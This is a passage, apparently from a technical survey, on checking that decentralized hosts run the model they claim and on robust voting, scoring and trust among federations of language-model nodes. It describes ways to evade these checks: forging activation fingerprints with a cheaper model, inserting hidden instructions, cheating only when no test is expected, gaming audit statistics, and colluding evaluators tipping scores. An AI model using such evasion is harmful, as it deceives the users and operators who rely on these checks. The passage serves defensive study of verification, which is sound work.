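Most hosts run ordinary serving software, so a practical check has to tolerate rounding differences. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes while generating each token. Every 32 tokens, the node records the 128 largest activations in the final layer and compresses them into a 258-byte fingerprint. A checker with the same model runs it over the finished text and compares the values. Rounding affects large activations least, so they stay nearly the same when the GPU changes. The checker can process all the tokens at once, which is much faster than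 generating them one by one.

Computers store each of these values as an exponent, which gives its rough size, and further digits. TOPLOC rejects a fingerprint if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ or if the remaining digits are too far apart. Honest runs on different GPUs and attention software had at most 28 mismatched exponents, while runs with the wrong model had at least 125. When Ong and colleagues added a hidden instruction to praise tacos, at least 67 exponents differed. The method made no errors in their tests.

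The check is less reliable at detecting quantisation, which means storing a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory and computation. Ong and colleagues found only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit versions, and expect to separate them reliably only when the node and the checker use the same hardware and attention software. Small changes to the prompt and light additional training are also hard to detect. A malicious customer might also search for prompts that cause unusually large rounding errors, to make honest nodes fail the check.

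A more serious gap is that the fingerprint does not depend on how the node produced the text. A node can have a small model write the answer, then run the large model over it once to produce valid fingerprints, which avoids the slow part of running the large model. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) points out that a node could do the same with any text, including an answer it has tampered with.

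### Comparing tokens with a trusted re-run

Karvonen and colleagues also check the choice of tokens. In their method, Token-DiFR, the customer and the node use the same random seed. For each possible token i, the sampling software takes the logit ℓᵢ, adds a random number gᵢ multiplied by the temperature T, and picks the token with the highest total:

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

The checker runs a trusted copy of the model over the node's text with the same seed. At each position, it subtracts the total for the node's token from the highest total. The difference is zero if the checker and the node picked the same token, which happens more than 98 percent of the time with honest nodes. It is small if rounding swapped two tokens with close totals, and large if the model was very unlikely to pick the node's token. The checker averages the differences over many tokens and compares the result with the average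 for honest runs.

The node does no extra work, and the checker needs a copy of the weights and one fast pass over the text. The table below gives results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models Karvonen and colleagues tested. Each figure is the chance that a batch of tokens from a deviating node scores worse than an honest batch, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| What the node changed | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
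|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights quantised to 4 bits | 0.978 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Stored attention data quantised to 8 bits | 0.832 | 0.922 | 0.979 | 1.000 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.528 | 0.556 | 0.624 | 0.769 |

If a checker may wrongly flag at most 1 percent of honest batches, it needs about 1,000 tokens to reliably detect the 4-bit weights and 10,000 to detect the 8-bit attention data. The checker mostly missed the small temperature change because the honest runs came from different GPU set-ups and already varied. When it used the same GPU type and software as the node, it detected this change within a few thousand tokens.

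Karvonen and colleagues also built a version that compares compressed activations. It detects 4-bit weights from two tokens and needs 25 to 75 percent less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy. But like TOPLOC, it cannot show whether the model generated the text.

An average over thousands of tokens reveals a node that cheats all the time, but the average hardly changes if the node alters one answer in 10,000, as in the earlier payroll example. If the checker happens to re-run that answer, the inserted words should receive high scores. However, Karvonen and colleagues tested systematic faults, not a few changed words in a single answer.

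A host may also cheat only when it does not expect a test. Customers can check any host of an open-weight model at temperature zero without agreeing on a seed, but a dishonest host could run the right model for those requests and a cheaper one for the rest. To check requests at higher temperatures, customers need hosts that accept their seeds and disclose how they sample.

### Statistical tests on samples

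A customer who cannot set the seed or see activations can still check the model by collecting its answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses a standard two-sample test. The auditor sends the same prompts to the host and to a trusted copy of the model, then calculates whether the two sets of answers plausibly come from the same distribution. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai and colleagues, 2025) lists what a host might substitute: a smaller model from the same family, a quantised version, a model from another family, or a further-trained version.

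Such audits can be very cheap. *Forty Questions* (2026) identifies models by their one-word answers. Its audit sent 96 questions, four times each, to 104 endpoints on OpenRouter, where an endpoint is one provider's offering of one model. This cost $7.20, or about seven cents per endpoint. Other tests need more samples. The Rank-based Uniformity Test, which Karvonen and colleagues discuss, typically generates 100 reference answers per prompt.

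These tests can miss subtle changes to a model. The Rank-based Uniformity Test could not reliably distinguish 8-bit models from the originals. *KBF* (2026), which fingerprints a model by the limits of its knowledge, raised no false alarms when it compared 15 endpoints with their own earlier answers. But it also passed every provider it tested for two open-weight models, including some that served 8-bit or 4-bit versions.

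A dishonest host can also target the statistic the auditor measures. Karvonen and colleagues adjusted a quantised model's temperature until its tokens were, on average, as likely under the original model as the original's own tokens. A test based on that average then did little better than guessing, while Token-DiFR still detected the substitution. A host can also send only some of its traffic to a cheaper model. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) reports that a study of substitution audits found output-based checks unreliable against both this tactic and quantisation. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tries to estimate the substituted share directly. Passing a test is therefore weak evidence of honesty, and *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of unofficial services that claim to offer commercial models, warns against treating a pass as a certificate.

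The auditor also needs a stable reference. *KBF* found that one model's answers changed enough within nine weeks to raise its mismatch rate from 1.7 to 7.8 percent, and reproduced the change on the developer's official service. *Forty Questions* also compares each host with the other hosts of the same model but, as in any vote, the majority can be wrong. If most hosts run the same quantised version, the host running the original looks like the outlier.

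### Differences between real hosts

Audits of commercial hosts regularly find output that differs from that of the claimed model. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports that Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints for Llama models and found 11 whose answers did not fit the published weights. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues checked five hosts of Llama 3.1 8B at temperature zero, using about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's output was close to the original 16-bit model and SiliconFlow's was close to an 8-bit version, as each had advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra deviated more.

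The Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI publishes a test for hosts of its open-weight Kimi models. It sends 4,000 requests to each host and examines the tool calls, which are structured commands a model uses to have another program do something, such as run a search. One score measures how closely the host matches Moonshot's own service in when it makes a call. Another gives the share of calls in the correct format. Moonshot's *K2 Vendor Verifier* lists results from 15 November 2025 for two models.

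For Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot's service made 1,958 tool calls, all correctly formatted. The host Chutes made 3,657, of which 83 percent were correctly formatted. Its agreement score was 68 percent, below Moonshot's minimum of 73 percent. For the older K2 0905, Nebius made about half as many calls as Moonshot and scored 51 percent, below the minimum of 80 percent. Five other hosts, including Fireworks and DeepInfra, met that minimum, and at least 99.7 percent of their calls were correctly formatted.

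Even on Moonshot's own service, repeated runs of K2 Thinking had an average agreement score of only 76 percent, so the acceptable minimum was 73 percent. A threshold set without measuring this variation would have failed every host.

Moonshot has since released a broader set of six tests alongside its K2.6 model. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports widespread differences between the company's official service and outside hosts. Running all six tests takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, so they suit occasional inspections better than checks on individual queries.

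### Why a deviation does not prove malice

The Kimi results include deployments that nobody had a reason to degrade. When a developer ran K2 0905 on vLLM, a popular open-source serving program, only 218 tool calls succeeded, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's service. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* traces most of the failures to three software faults. vLLM left out the marker that prompts the model to begin its reply. It also converted empty messages into a form that Kimi's prompt template could not handle and discarded valid calls whose labels had a slightly unusual format. Fixes to the prompt template raised successful calls to about 1,000.

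About a quarter of the calls still failed, often because the model called tools that the request did not offer. Moonshot's service has a component that prevents this, which vLLM lacked. A host could therefore run the exact published weights and still differ from the official service.

Old settings can have the same effect. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an earlier Llama prompt format with an older built-in instruction, which probably explains much of their deviation. Model files can also be faulty, and *Broken on Arrival* documents examples among the quantised files in public libraries. Even a model's developer can overlook such a problem. Karvonen and colleagues cite a bug at Anthropic that kept its service from choosing the most likely tokens and went undetected for weeks.

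*Token Arena* (2026), a benchmark of hosted models, scores how closely each endpoint matches the developer's own service, but it does not penalise hosts that openly label a version as quantised. A customer may reasonably prefer a cheaper 8-bit version. A federation should therefore specify the number format, prompt template and sampling method as well as the model's name. Otherwise the coordinator cannot tell whether a node has broken its commitment or made a permitted choice. A node that fails should get a repeat test and a chance to fix its software, but the coordinator still has good reason to withhold queries until the node passes, because a wrong answer harms the user whatever caused it.

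### What a passed check establishes

A check can establish at most that the node ran the stated model on the stated input and returned the result. The input matters because a node can run the right model but secretly add instructions, like the line about tacos. None of the methods establishes that the answer is true. If a model has learned the wrong dose for a drug, the activations of honest nodes will still match, the trusted re-run will choose the same tokens, and a cryptographic proof will confirm that the model produced the answer. To catch the mistake, the coordinator needs evidence from outside the model, such as a medical reference or an answer from a different model.

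## Combining answers from different models

Honest nodes in a mixed-model federation may give different answers, so the coordinator needs an aggregator to combine them. If a task has a fixed list of possible answers, the aggregator can count votes or combine the nodes' probabilities. With free text, the coordinator first has to group the answers by meaning or have them scored.

### Five aggregators and one liar

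Suppose five nodes with different models classify an e-mail as phishing, spam or harmless. Each returns three probabilities that add up to 1. The e-mail is a phishing attempt, and an attacker who controls node E wants it to get through.

| Node | Phishing | Spam | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| D | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
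| E (compromised) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Node D is honest but mistaken. On average, the four honest nodes give phishing 0.53 and harmless 0.30. The coordinator does not know that E is lying, and its result depends on the aggregator:

| Aggregator | How it works | Phishing | Spam | Harmless | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Averages each column | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.44 | Harmless |
| Majority vote | Counts each node's most likely class | 3 votes | 0 votes | 2 votes | Phishing |
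| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | Drops the f highest and f lowest values in each column (here one of each) and averages the rest | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.37 | Phishing |
| Coordinate-wise median | Takes the middle value in each column | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.35 | Phishing |
| Geometric median | Treats answers as points in space and finds the point with the smallest total distance to them | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.37 | Phishing |

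Only the mean fails in this case, but all five aggregators return "harmless" if node C, still honest, is less sure and answers 0.40, 0.10 and 0.50. The honest nodes would still favour phishing on average, by 0.51 to 0.38.

Node E can do only limited damage to the mean here because a probability cannot exceed 1. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) studies panels of language models that grade answers. It proves that one faulty judge can shift the mean of a panel of any size by any amount if nothing limits the scores. The judge need not be malicious. For example, the smallest model tested returned unreadable output for 33 percent of the multilingual prompts in one benchmark, and the software recorded these as zeros.

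Acharya and colleagues prefer the geometric median to the trimmed mean because the median does not require an estimate of f. If that estimate is wrong, the coordinator either trims too few values and keeps some false ones or trims too many and discards good ones. However, if the judges' errors are only random noise, the plain mean is the most accurate.

### Votes when honest nodes disagree

In a same-model committee, f + 1 matching votes are enough because at least one comes from an honest node. With different models, an honest node can be wrong, and its vote plus f false ones can give a wrong answer the required f + 1 votes.

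A safer rule accepts the leading answer only if it is more than f votes ahead of the runner-up. At most f of its votes come from compromised nodes, so it must also be the most common answer among the honest nodes. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (Xu, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) proves this and shows that no smaller lead guarantees it.

One test of a voting protocol used ten language-model agents, two of them compromised, to judge whether evidence supported a claim about the climate, refuted it or was insufficient. On one claim, the honest agents split five to three for "insufficient" over "support". The two attackers voted "support", which tied the vote at five each, and the protocol's published tie-break rule then chose "support". Requiring a lead of one vote stops this attack. Requiring a lead of three, as the theorem does for two compromised agents (f = 2), lowered the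 share of claims the protocol decided from 88 to 72 percent. When the attackers could read the honest answers before voting, the same requirement lowered the share from 92 to 64 percent. The guarantee covers only the honest agents' most common verdict, which differed from the dataset's label on 14 of 50 claims.

Without a trusted coordinator, the nodes also have to agree on the outcome of the vote. *Proof of Quality Inference (PoQI)* (Papaioannou, Mygdalis and Pitas, 2024) uses a version of PBFT to do this. PoQI is separate from Proof of Quality, the grading scheme described earlier. The primary announces the class its model predicts, and the other nodes compare it with their own predictions. If at least half of them disagree, the next node becomes primary. Otherwise, the primary combines the matching predictions, and the nodes confirm the result in two rounds that each require 2f + 1 matching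 messages. If no primary wins enough support, the nodes decide by the reward points they earned in earlier rounds.

Papaioannou and colleagues tested PoQI with seven image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories. When one node sent random output, the accuracy of a weighted average fell from 95 percent to about 16 percent. Six confident nodes should easily outweigh one, so the faulty node's numbers were probably not limited to valid probabilities. A coordinator can prevent this by rejecting any output that contains negative numbers or does not add up to 1.

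Majority voting stayed at about 95 percent, the same as PoQI. PBFT helped by making all honest nodes record the same result, which plain majority voting did not always do. This problem does not arise when a coordinator counts the votes. PoQI also worked with three faulty nodes out of seven, more than PBFT is guaranteed to tolerate, but these nodes sent random outputs and did not coordinate an attack.

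### Why a good average can pick the wrong class

*Robust Federated Inference* (Dhasade et al., ICLR 2026) analyses how well an aggregator can protect a vote on probabilities. The paper assumes a trusted coordinator and allows fewer than half of the n nodes to be compromised. Because the compromised nodes may change with every query, the coordinator cannot use past behaviour to decide which nodes to distrust.

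They start from a standard definition of robust averaging. Take any n answers and any n − f of them, which stand for the honest ones. Let m be the mean of these n − f answers and V their average squared distance from m. A rule R is (f, κ)-robust if its result always satisfies

‖R − m‖² ≤ κ × V

where ‖R − m‖ is the distance between the result and the honest mean. The attackers can therefore shift the result only in proportion to how much the honest nodes disagree. If all honest nodes give the same answer, V is zero and the attackers have no influence. The number κ depends on the rule, and a smaller κ means better protection. For the coordinate-wise trimmed mean,

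κ = 6f/(n − 2f) × (1 + f/(n − 2f))

A rule for combining answers can stay close to the mean of the honest models' answers and still make the coordinator pick the wrong class. Dhasade and colleagues show this with three honest models that return (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0.50, 0.47, 0.03). The mean of these answers is (0.50, 0.49, 0.01), so the first class wins. A robust rule might instead return (0.49, 0.50, 0.01), which is only 0.014 away but makes the second class win. Moving the third model's first two probabilities closer together makes the distance needed to change the class as small as one likes.

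Safety therefore depends on two quantities. The margin is the gap between the two most likely classes in the average of all n models' uncorrupted answers. The dissimilarity σ measures how much those answers vary: for each class, take the standard deviation of the n probabilities, and σ is the largest of these. Theorem 1 of Dhasade and colleagues states that the attackers cannot change the trimmed mean's choice of class if

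margin > 2 × (√(κn/(n − f)) + √(f/(n − f))) × σ

The first square root limits how far the trimmed mean can be from the honest nodes' mean. The second limits how far the honest nodes' mean can be from the average of the answers all n models would have given if no node were compromised. Together they limit the error in each class's probability. The factor of 2 is needed because the leading class's probability may fall by that much while the runner-up's rises by the same amount.

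With 17 nodes and f = 4, n − 2f is 9, so κ = 24/9 × (1 + 4/9) ≈ 3.85. The square roots are about 2.24 and 0.55, and the condition becomes

margin > 5.6 × σ

If σ is 0.05, the guarantee covers every query with a margin above 0.28. If σ is 0.18 or more, it covers none, because a margin cannot exceed 1. A query outside the guarantee may still be safe.

The factor grows quickly with f. With 17 nodes, it is 1.8 if one is compromised and 59 if eight are, the most that the threat model allows. With eight compromised, σ would have to be below 0.017. Different models can rarely be expected to agree that closely, so "fewer than half" overstates the protection that a federation of them gets in practice.

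### Training an aggregator against attacks

A coordinator with labelled examples can train a neural network to combine the answers. Dhasade and colleagues use a design called DeepSet, which passes each node's probabilities through the same small network, averages the results and passes the average through a second network that picks the class. Because the average doesn't depend on the order of the nodes, training only has to cover the possible sets of lying nodes. With 17 nodes, of which one to four lie, there are 3,213 such sets.

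For each training example, the software tries 300 random sets of nodes sending false probabilities. It searches for the false probabilities that damage the result most, and adjusts the network to pick the right class anyway. This adversarial training takes about an hour and a half, compared with one to three minutes without it. When answering real queries, the aggregator uses a trimmed mean instead of the average between the two networks.

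To test the defence, Dhasade and colleagues designed the Strongest Inverted Attack, in which compromised nodes put all their probability on the most plausible wrong class because it needs the smallest change to win. In the stronger version, the nodes have access to the coordinator's aggregator and the result it would give without an attack. In the weaker version, each node uses its own model's second choice. Other attacks promote the least likely class or one unlike the correct class. The sixth attack, projected gradient descent, searches step by step for the most damaging outputs, much as adversarial training does.

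The tests used 17 small classifiers, four of them compromised. The datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories of pictures, and AG-News, which has four news topics. Each classifier learned from a different share of the data, so that honest models would disagree. The table gives accuracy under whichever attack lowered it most.

| Dataset | Plain DeepSet, five attacks | DeepSet with both defences, five attacks | Best fixed rule, all six attacks | DeepSet with both defences, all six attacks |
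|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.0% | 51.4% | 27.8% | 48.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 47.4% | 68.0% | 44.9% | 49.6% |
| AG-News | 76.4% | 77.5% | 55.3% | 77.5% |

The five-attack columns leave out the gradient search because the defended network had trained against it and the plain one had not. Leaving it out makes the defence look stronger in absolute terms. On CIFAR-10, the defended network's worst result falls from 51.4 to 48.2 percent when the gradient search is included. The five-attack figures for CIFAR-100 also match those for a more even division of the training data, where the models disagree less. With the division used in the rest of the table, the defended network's worst CIFAR-100 result over the five attacks was 63.7 percent.

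Trained aggregation helps, but four attackers among 17 nodes can still reduce accuracy considerably. Without attackers, the defended network reached 70.5 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 79.6 percent on CIFAR-100. The worst attack lowered these figures by 22 and 30 percentage points.

No fixed rule was best against every attack. On CIFAR-100, the geometric median did better than the coordinate-wise median when nodes inverted their outputs (75.4 versus 65.8 percent), but worse under the stronger version of the Strongest Inverted Attack (59.6 versus 62.9 percent). Robust rules also lower accuracy when there is no attack. With the most uneven training data, the mean scored 77.9 percent on CIFAR-100, the trimmed mean 74.0 and the coordinate-wise median 65.0.

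Part of this loss comes from discarding honest nodes that have information the others lack. *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026), which studies language models that each see different evidence, points out that an honest specialist can be an outlier for this reason. If one node in a medical federation has learned from cases of a rare disease, its correct diagnosis may look like an attack.

### Grouping free text by meaning

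A classifier returns a short list of probabilities, but a language model may return several paragraphs. To hold a vote on such answers, the coordinator has to decide which ones mean the same thing. It usually does this by comparing their embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed from texts so that similar meanings produce vectors pointing in similar directions. The coordinator can treat two answers as equivalent if the angle between their embeddings is small enough.

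Xu and colleagues found no angle that works for free-text explanations. Their attackers gave the same verdict as the honest agents and cited real evidence, but corrupted the reasoning. Some widened or narrowed the conclusion (changing "in some regions" to "worldwide" would widen it). Others replaced the argument with one the evidence did not support.

The protocol accepted explanations whose embeddings were within 37 degrees of a central one. Half of the honest explanations were within about 30 degrees of the honest centre, but one in ten was more than 57 degrees away. Typical attacks were between 33 and 49 degrees away, so a limit wide enough to keep 90 percent of the honest explanations also lets in most of the attacks. Embeddings are supposed to ignore wording and capture topic and opinion, and these attacks leave the topic and opinion unchanged.

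A much simpler test, which counts how many of an explanation's words also appear in most of the others, did better. With a threshold that wrongly rejected 5 percent of honest explanations, it caught 38 to 80 percent of false ones, depending on the attack, while the embedding caught at most 8 percent. Telling the attacker to imitate honest writing had little effect. Xu and colleagues expect the word count to fail against an attacker who reuses the honest words but reverses the relationships between them, for example by swapping cause and effect, but they did not test this.

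Limiting the length of answers helped more than changing the test. When Xu and colleagues asked for at most six words, the typical honest answer moved from 25 degrees from the centre to about one degree, while the typical attack stayed at 38 or 39. The experiment covered only eight tasks. The honest answers moved closer because they were almost identical strings, so the coordinator could compare the text directly. Similarly, the seven nodes that recommend the same drug dose in seven different sentences would match if the coordinator asked only for a number and a unit. It could then hold an ordinary vote on the dose, but any accompanying explanation would remain unchecked.

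### Scoring answers instead of matching them

Some tasks, such as writing a summary, have no short answer to extract, so the federation can instead ask other nodes which answer is best. In earlier designs, one node acts as leader and proposes its answer, and the others vote for it if they consider it good enough. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) describes two weaknesses. A compromised leader wastes a round, and several in succession can delay the answer for a long time. The vote can also settle on a mediocre answer. If seven nodes each vote for any proposal at least as good as their own, the fourth-best answer wins a majority without the three better ones being considered.

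Jo and Park's system, DecentLLMs, has no leader. A group of workers answers the question in parallel, and a separate group of evaluators scores every answer. The evaluators give each answer up to 20 points on each of five criteria:

- whether it contradicts known facts
- whether it invents facts
- whether it follows the instructions
- whether it fits the context
- whether its logic holds

The evaluators share their scores through a broadcast protocol that prevents any of them from sending different scores to different recipients. Each evaluator then calculates the geometric median of the five-part scores for every answer, and the answer whose median has the highest total is selected. The design assumes that most of the answering models and most of the evaluators are honest, and that the network delivers messages within a known time.

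On 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark, DecentLLMs chose a correct answer 71 times. Jo and Park estimated that leader-based voting would do so 64 times with a two-thirds quorum and 50 times with a simple majority. Instead of running the leader-based systems, they ranked the workers' answers and assumed that the leader proposed the weakest one that could still win, so the comparison shows those designs at their worst.

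The evaluators, which included Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3, were also mostly stronger than the workers, which were small open-weight models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters. Jo and Park did not test whether a strong evaluator could have answered the questions better alone, or whether counting the workers' multiple-choice letters would have worked as well. The 71 percent is therefore weak evidence for the scoring method.

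The evidence on delay is clearer. Reaching agreement on the scores took about 221 seconds regardless of how many agents were compromised, while the simulated delay of the leader-based designs grew with each bad leader. But 221 seconds is far too long for a chat service, even when there is no attack.

### Trusting the evaluators

Scoring lets the coordinator compare answers that share no wording, but the result depends on the evaluators. In another test, Jo and Park started with eight honest evaluators and added compromised ones, which gave full marks to a compromised worker and zero to everyone else. The system still chose a correct answer with six compromised evaluators, but with seven, still a minority of the 15, it chose the compromised worker's answer. The geometric median limits how far a minority can shift a score, but on a scale that ends at 100, even a limited shift can change the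 winner.

That test covered a single question, and the false answer was easy to recognise because Jo and Park had made compromised workers insert advertisements and change numbers at random. Evaluators are less reliable when a wrong answer is plausible. In the same example, with eight honest evaluators and one compromised, the winning answer was correct and scored 88.2, but an honest worker's wrong answer scored 83.0 and another worker's correct answer only 55.6.

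The published scores show that changing one evaluator's score might be enough to tip such a contest. The compromised evaluator gave zero to both the correct answer, which won, and the plausible wrong answer, because it was promoting its accomplice. If it had given the plausible wrong answer 100 instead, the ordinary median of that answer's nine total scores would have risen from 82 to 85, above the correct answer's 84. The geometric median of the five-part scores might give a different result, but an attacker that can promote an honest node's mistake clearly does not need to submit a false answer of its own.

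A federation therefore has to consider how many evaluators are compromised, who chose them, and whether they make the same mistakes, just as it does for workers. In the running example, 2.8 percent of seven-member panels drawn at random have a compromised majority, and such a panel can pick a false answer even if six of the seven workers are honest. A query with seven workers and seven evaluators also takes at least 14 model runs, and each evaluator has to read all seven answers.

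*Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (2026) proposes robust rules such as the median and the trimmed mean to limit the effect of extreme scores from malicious evaluators. But these rules cannot correct for a criterion that honest evaluators measure badly. *A Multi-Dimensional Quality Scoring Framework for Decentralized LLM Inference* recommends testing each criterion for reliability and removing the unreliable ones before combining the scores. This testing requires answers whose quality is already known, which is a form of outside check.

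In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026), each node scores its neighbours' answers itself instead of relying on a separate panel. It discards the F lowest-scoring answers, where F is the number of bad neighbours it allows for, and uses the rest to revise its own answer over several rounds. Nodes don't have to trust each other's scores, but each relies on its own model to identify bad answers, so a node with a weak model may discard the best answer.

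## Trust scores and weighted votes

The aggregators described so far ignore a node's history, so a node that has returned a thousand good answers counts for no more than one that returned a false answer yesterday. A trust score lets the coordinator take that history into account. Its designer has to decide what counts as evidence, how new evidence changes the score, and what the score affects.

### From results to a score

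The simplest rule is a moving average. Each time the coordinator learns whether an answer was good (1) or bad (0), it computes

new score = λ × old score + (1 − λ) × result

The factor λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old score carries over into the new one. With λ = 0.95, one bad answer lowers a score of 0.80 to 0.76. *Fortytwo* (Larin, Naumenko and colleagues, 2025) uses moving averages in a network whose nodes answer questions and rank each other's answers.

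A moving average does not show how much evidence lies behind it. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a score for online marketplaces that starts from two counts, r good reports and s bad ones:

score = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

A newcomer starts at 0.5, and a node with seven good reports and one bad one scores 8/10, or 0.8. The formula comes from the Beta distribution and estimates the probability that the next result will be good, assuming every success rate was equally likely at the start. The estimate becomes more reliable as the total number of reports, r + s, grows.

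Nodes change, so Jøsang and Ismail let old reports fade. Jia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenCLAW-Nexus*, build a system for federated training on a version of this score. They keep two totals, A for good results and B for bad ones, which both start at 1. Before adding a new result, they multiply both totals by an ageing factor λ of 0.95:

A ← 0.95 × A + result

B ← 0.95 × B + (1 − result)

score = A / (A + B)

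The sum A + B approaches 20, because 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 20. Once the sum reaches 20, the score behaves exactly like a moving average with λ = 0.95. The totals are still useful for recognising new nodes, whose sum is small. Jia and colleagues keep these nodes out of sensitive votes.

Both rules need someone who sees all the results. In a network without a coordinator, each node knows only its own dealings. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, solved this for file sharing by letting trust spread from node to node. Node i subtracts its bad experiences with node j from its good ones and replaces negative results with zero. It then divides by the total over all nodes, so that its opinions c_ij add up to 1. The global trust t_j of node j depends on what the others think of it, and trusted nodes' opinions count for more:

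t_j = (1 − a) × Σᵢ c_ij t_i + a × p_j

Here p_j is an equal share for each node on a short list of pre-trusted nodes and zero for every other node, and a is a constant between 0 and 1. The nodes repeat the calculation until the values settle, which took fewer than ten rounds in a simulation with 1,000 nodes.

The pre-trusted nodes are essential. Suppose a ring of colluders trusts only its own members, while honest nodes place a small fraction e of their trust in the ring. The ring's share T of all trust then satisfies

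T = (1 − a) × (T + e × (1 − T))

If a is zero, the only solution is T = 1, however small e is, because trust flows into the ring and never leaves. With a = 0.1, a ring that has earned 1 percent of the honest nodes' trust ends up with 8 percent of the total, and one that has earned 5 percent ends up with 31 percent. The pre-trusted list limits this amplification but does not remove it, and the limit disappears if a ring member gets onto the list.

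### Agreement with the majority

These formulas can be no better than the results that go into them. A coordinator can get those results from an outside check, such as a question with a known answer or a trusted re-run, or it can mark a node as good whenever the node agrees with the majority. Many designs use agreement because it takes no extra work and is available for every query that several nodes answer. In Fortytwo, a node gains trust when its comparisons match the final ranking and when its own answer wins. *BLOCKS* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lowers a validator's score when its ratings differ from those of other validators. It also has a trusted service set a limit for acceptable ratings, and its security analysis assumes that honest validators dominate.

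Scoring nodes by agreement can lower the scores of nodes that are right. Suppose seven nodes, all with a score of 1, answer questions about a drug whose recommended dose has changed. Three honest nodes give the new dose. Two honest nodes still give the old one, and two compromised nodes join them, so the wrong answer wins by four votes to three. If the coordinator scores agreement with λ = 0.95, the three correct nodes fall to 0.49 after 14 such questions, while the others stay at 1. The two compromised nodes then hold 37 percent of the total weight, up from 29 percent.

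If the coordinator checks the same 14 answers against the current medical guideline, the trust scores of the four wrong nodes fall to 0.49 instead. The compromised nodes' share of the weight drops to 20 percent, and the correct answer wins the next vote with 61 percent.

Little evidence supports using agreement among evaluators as a sign of quality. *A Multi-Dimensional Quality Scoring Framework for Decentralized LLM Inference* reports a correlation of −0.38 between evaluators' agreement and answer quality across 2,000 answers. The correlation was strongly negative for question answering and weakly positive for summaries. The rank correlation was close to zero. One evaluator that tended to give good answers low scores may have contributed to these results.

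*Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* tests whether trust weights can correct for bad evaluators. Each evaluator scores an answer from 0 to 10. The system forms a weighted average, the consensus, and then updates each evaluator's weight w:

w ← w × (1 + η × (0.5 − d))

where d is the evaluator's distance from the consensus divided by 10, and η sets the speed. Upper and lower limits keep the weights in range. An evaluator loses weight only if its score is more than five points from the consensus. An attacker whose scores always lie four points from the consensus therefore gains trust.

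The simulation ran 5,000 rounds and drew three of five evaluators for each answer. The compromised evaluators added random noise to their scores, raised them, lowered them, or occasionally shifted them by a large amount. The next table shows how much each attack changed the average payment to the nodes that wrote the answers when four of the five evaluators were compromised.

| Attack | Plain mean | Median | Trust-weighted mean |
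|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | −1.1% | −0.5% | −1.1% |
| Occasional large shifts | −2.2% | −0.8% | −2.2% |
| Lowering scores | −52.1% | −57.2% | −52.2% |
| Raising scores | +39.3% | +44.9% | +39.4% |

The trust weights made almost no difference. Most evaluators usually stay close to the consensus, so their weights rise together until they reach the upper limit. The weights also help form the consensus that the system uses to judge evaluators, so attackers who shift the consensus also shift the standard they are judged by. The median reduced noise but did worse than the mean against coordinated attacks, because most of the scores in a typical sample came from attackers.

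The median helped when nobody attacked. Its correlation with reference quality was 0.75, compared with 0.58 for the plain mean. It limited the influence of one honest evaluator whose scores had a correlation of −0.49 with quality. The trust rule could hardly have identified this evaluator, because the evaluator's average distance from the consensus was about two points, well inside the five-point limit. The paper suggests adding occasional anchor tasks with more reliable marking, which are an outside check.

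### Counting weight instead of heads

If votes carry weights, the quorum conditions apply to weight. Let W be the total weight, W_B the weight of the compromised nodes and Q the weight a decision requires. The two requirements for a shared record become 2Q − W > W_B and Q ≤ W − W_B, and together they give

W_B < W / 3

When a coordinator compares answers from nodes running the same model, the honest nodes only have to outweigh the compromised ones, so the compromised nodes' combined weight, W_B, must stay below half the total weight, W / 2. The number of compromised nodes no longer appears in either condition.

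Jia and colleagues require larger quorums for more important decisions, from 67 percent of the weight for an ordinary training result to 90 percent for a protocol change. With a 90 percent quorum, attackers need at least 80 percent of the weight to get two conflicting decisions accepted, but anyone with more than 10 percent can block a decision.

The weights must stay fixed during a vote, and every voter must use the same ones. Otherwise two honest nodes could count the same votes and disagree about whether they form a quorum. Jia and colleagues prove safety for a single decision with fixed weights, but do not claim that the system keeps making progress while scores and membership change. Without a trusted coordinator, the table of scores is also a shared record that attackers may target. In EigenTrust, several nodes compute each score and a majority vote settles disagreements. Kamvar and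 colleagues acknowledge that a colluding group with more than 40 percent of the nodes could influence the result.

Scores help if the compromised nodes score lower than the honest ones. The following table applies this to the running example of 100 nodes, 20 of them compromised, and to committees of seven drawn at random.

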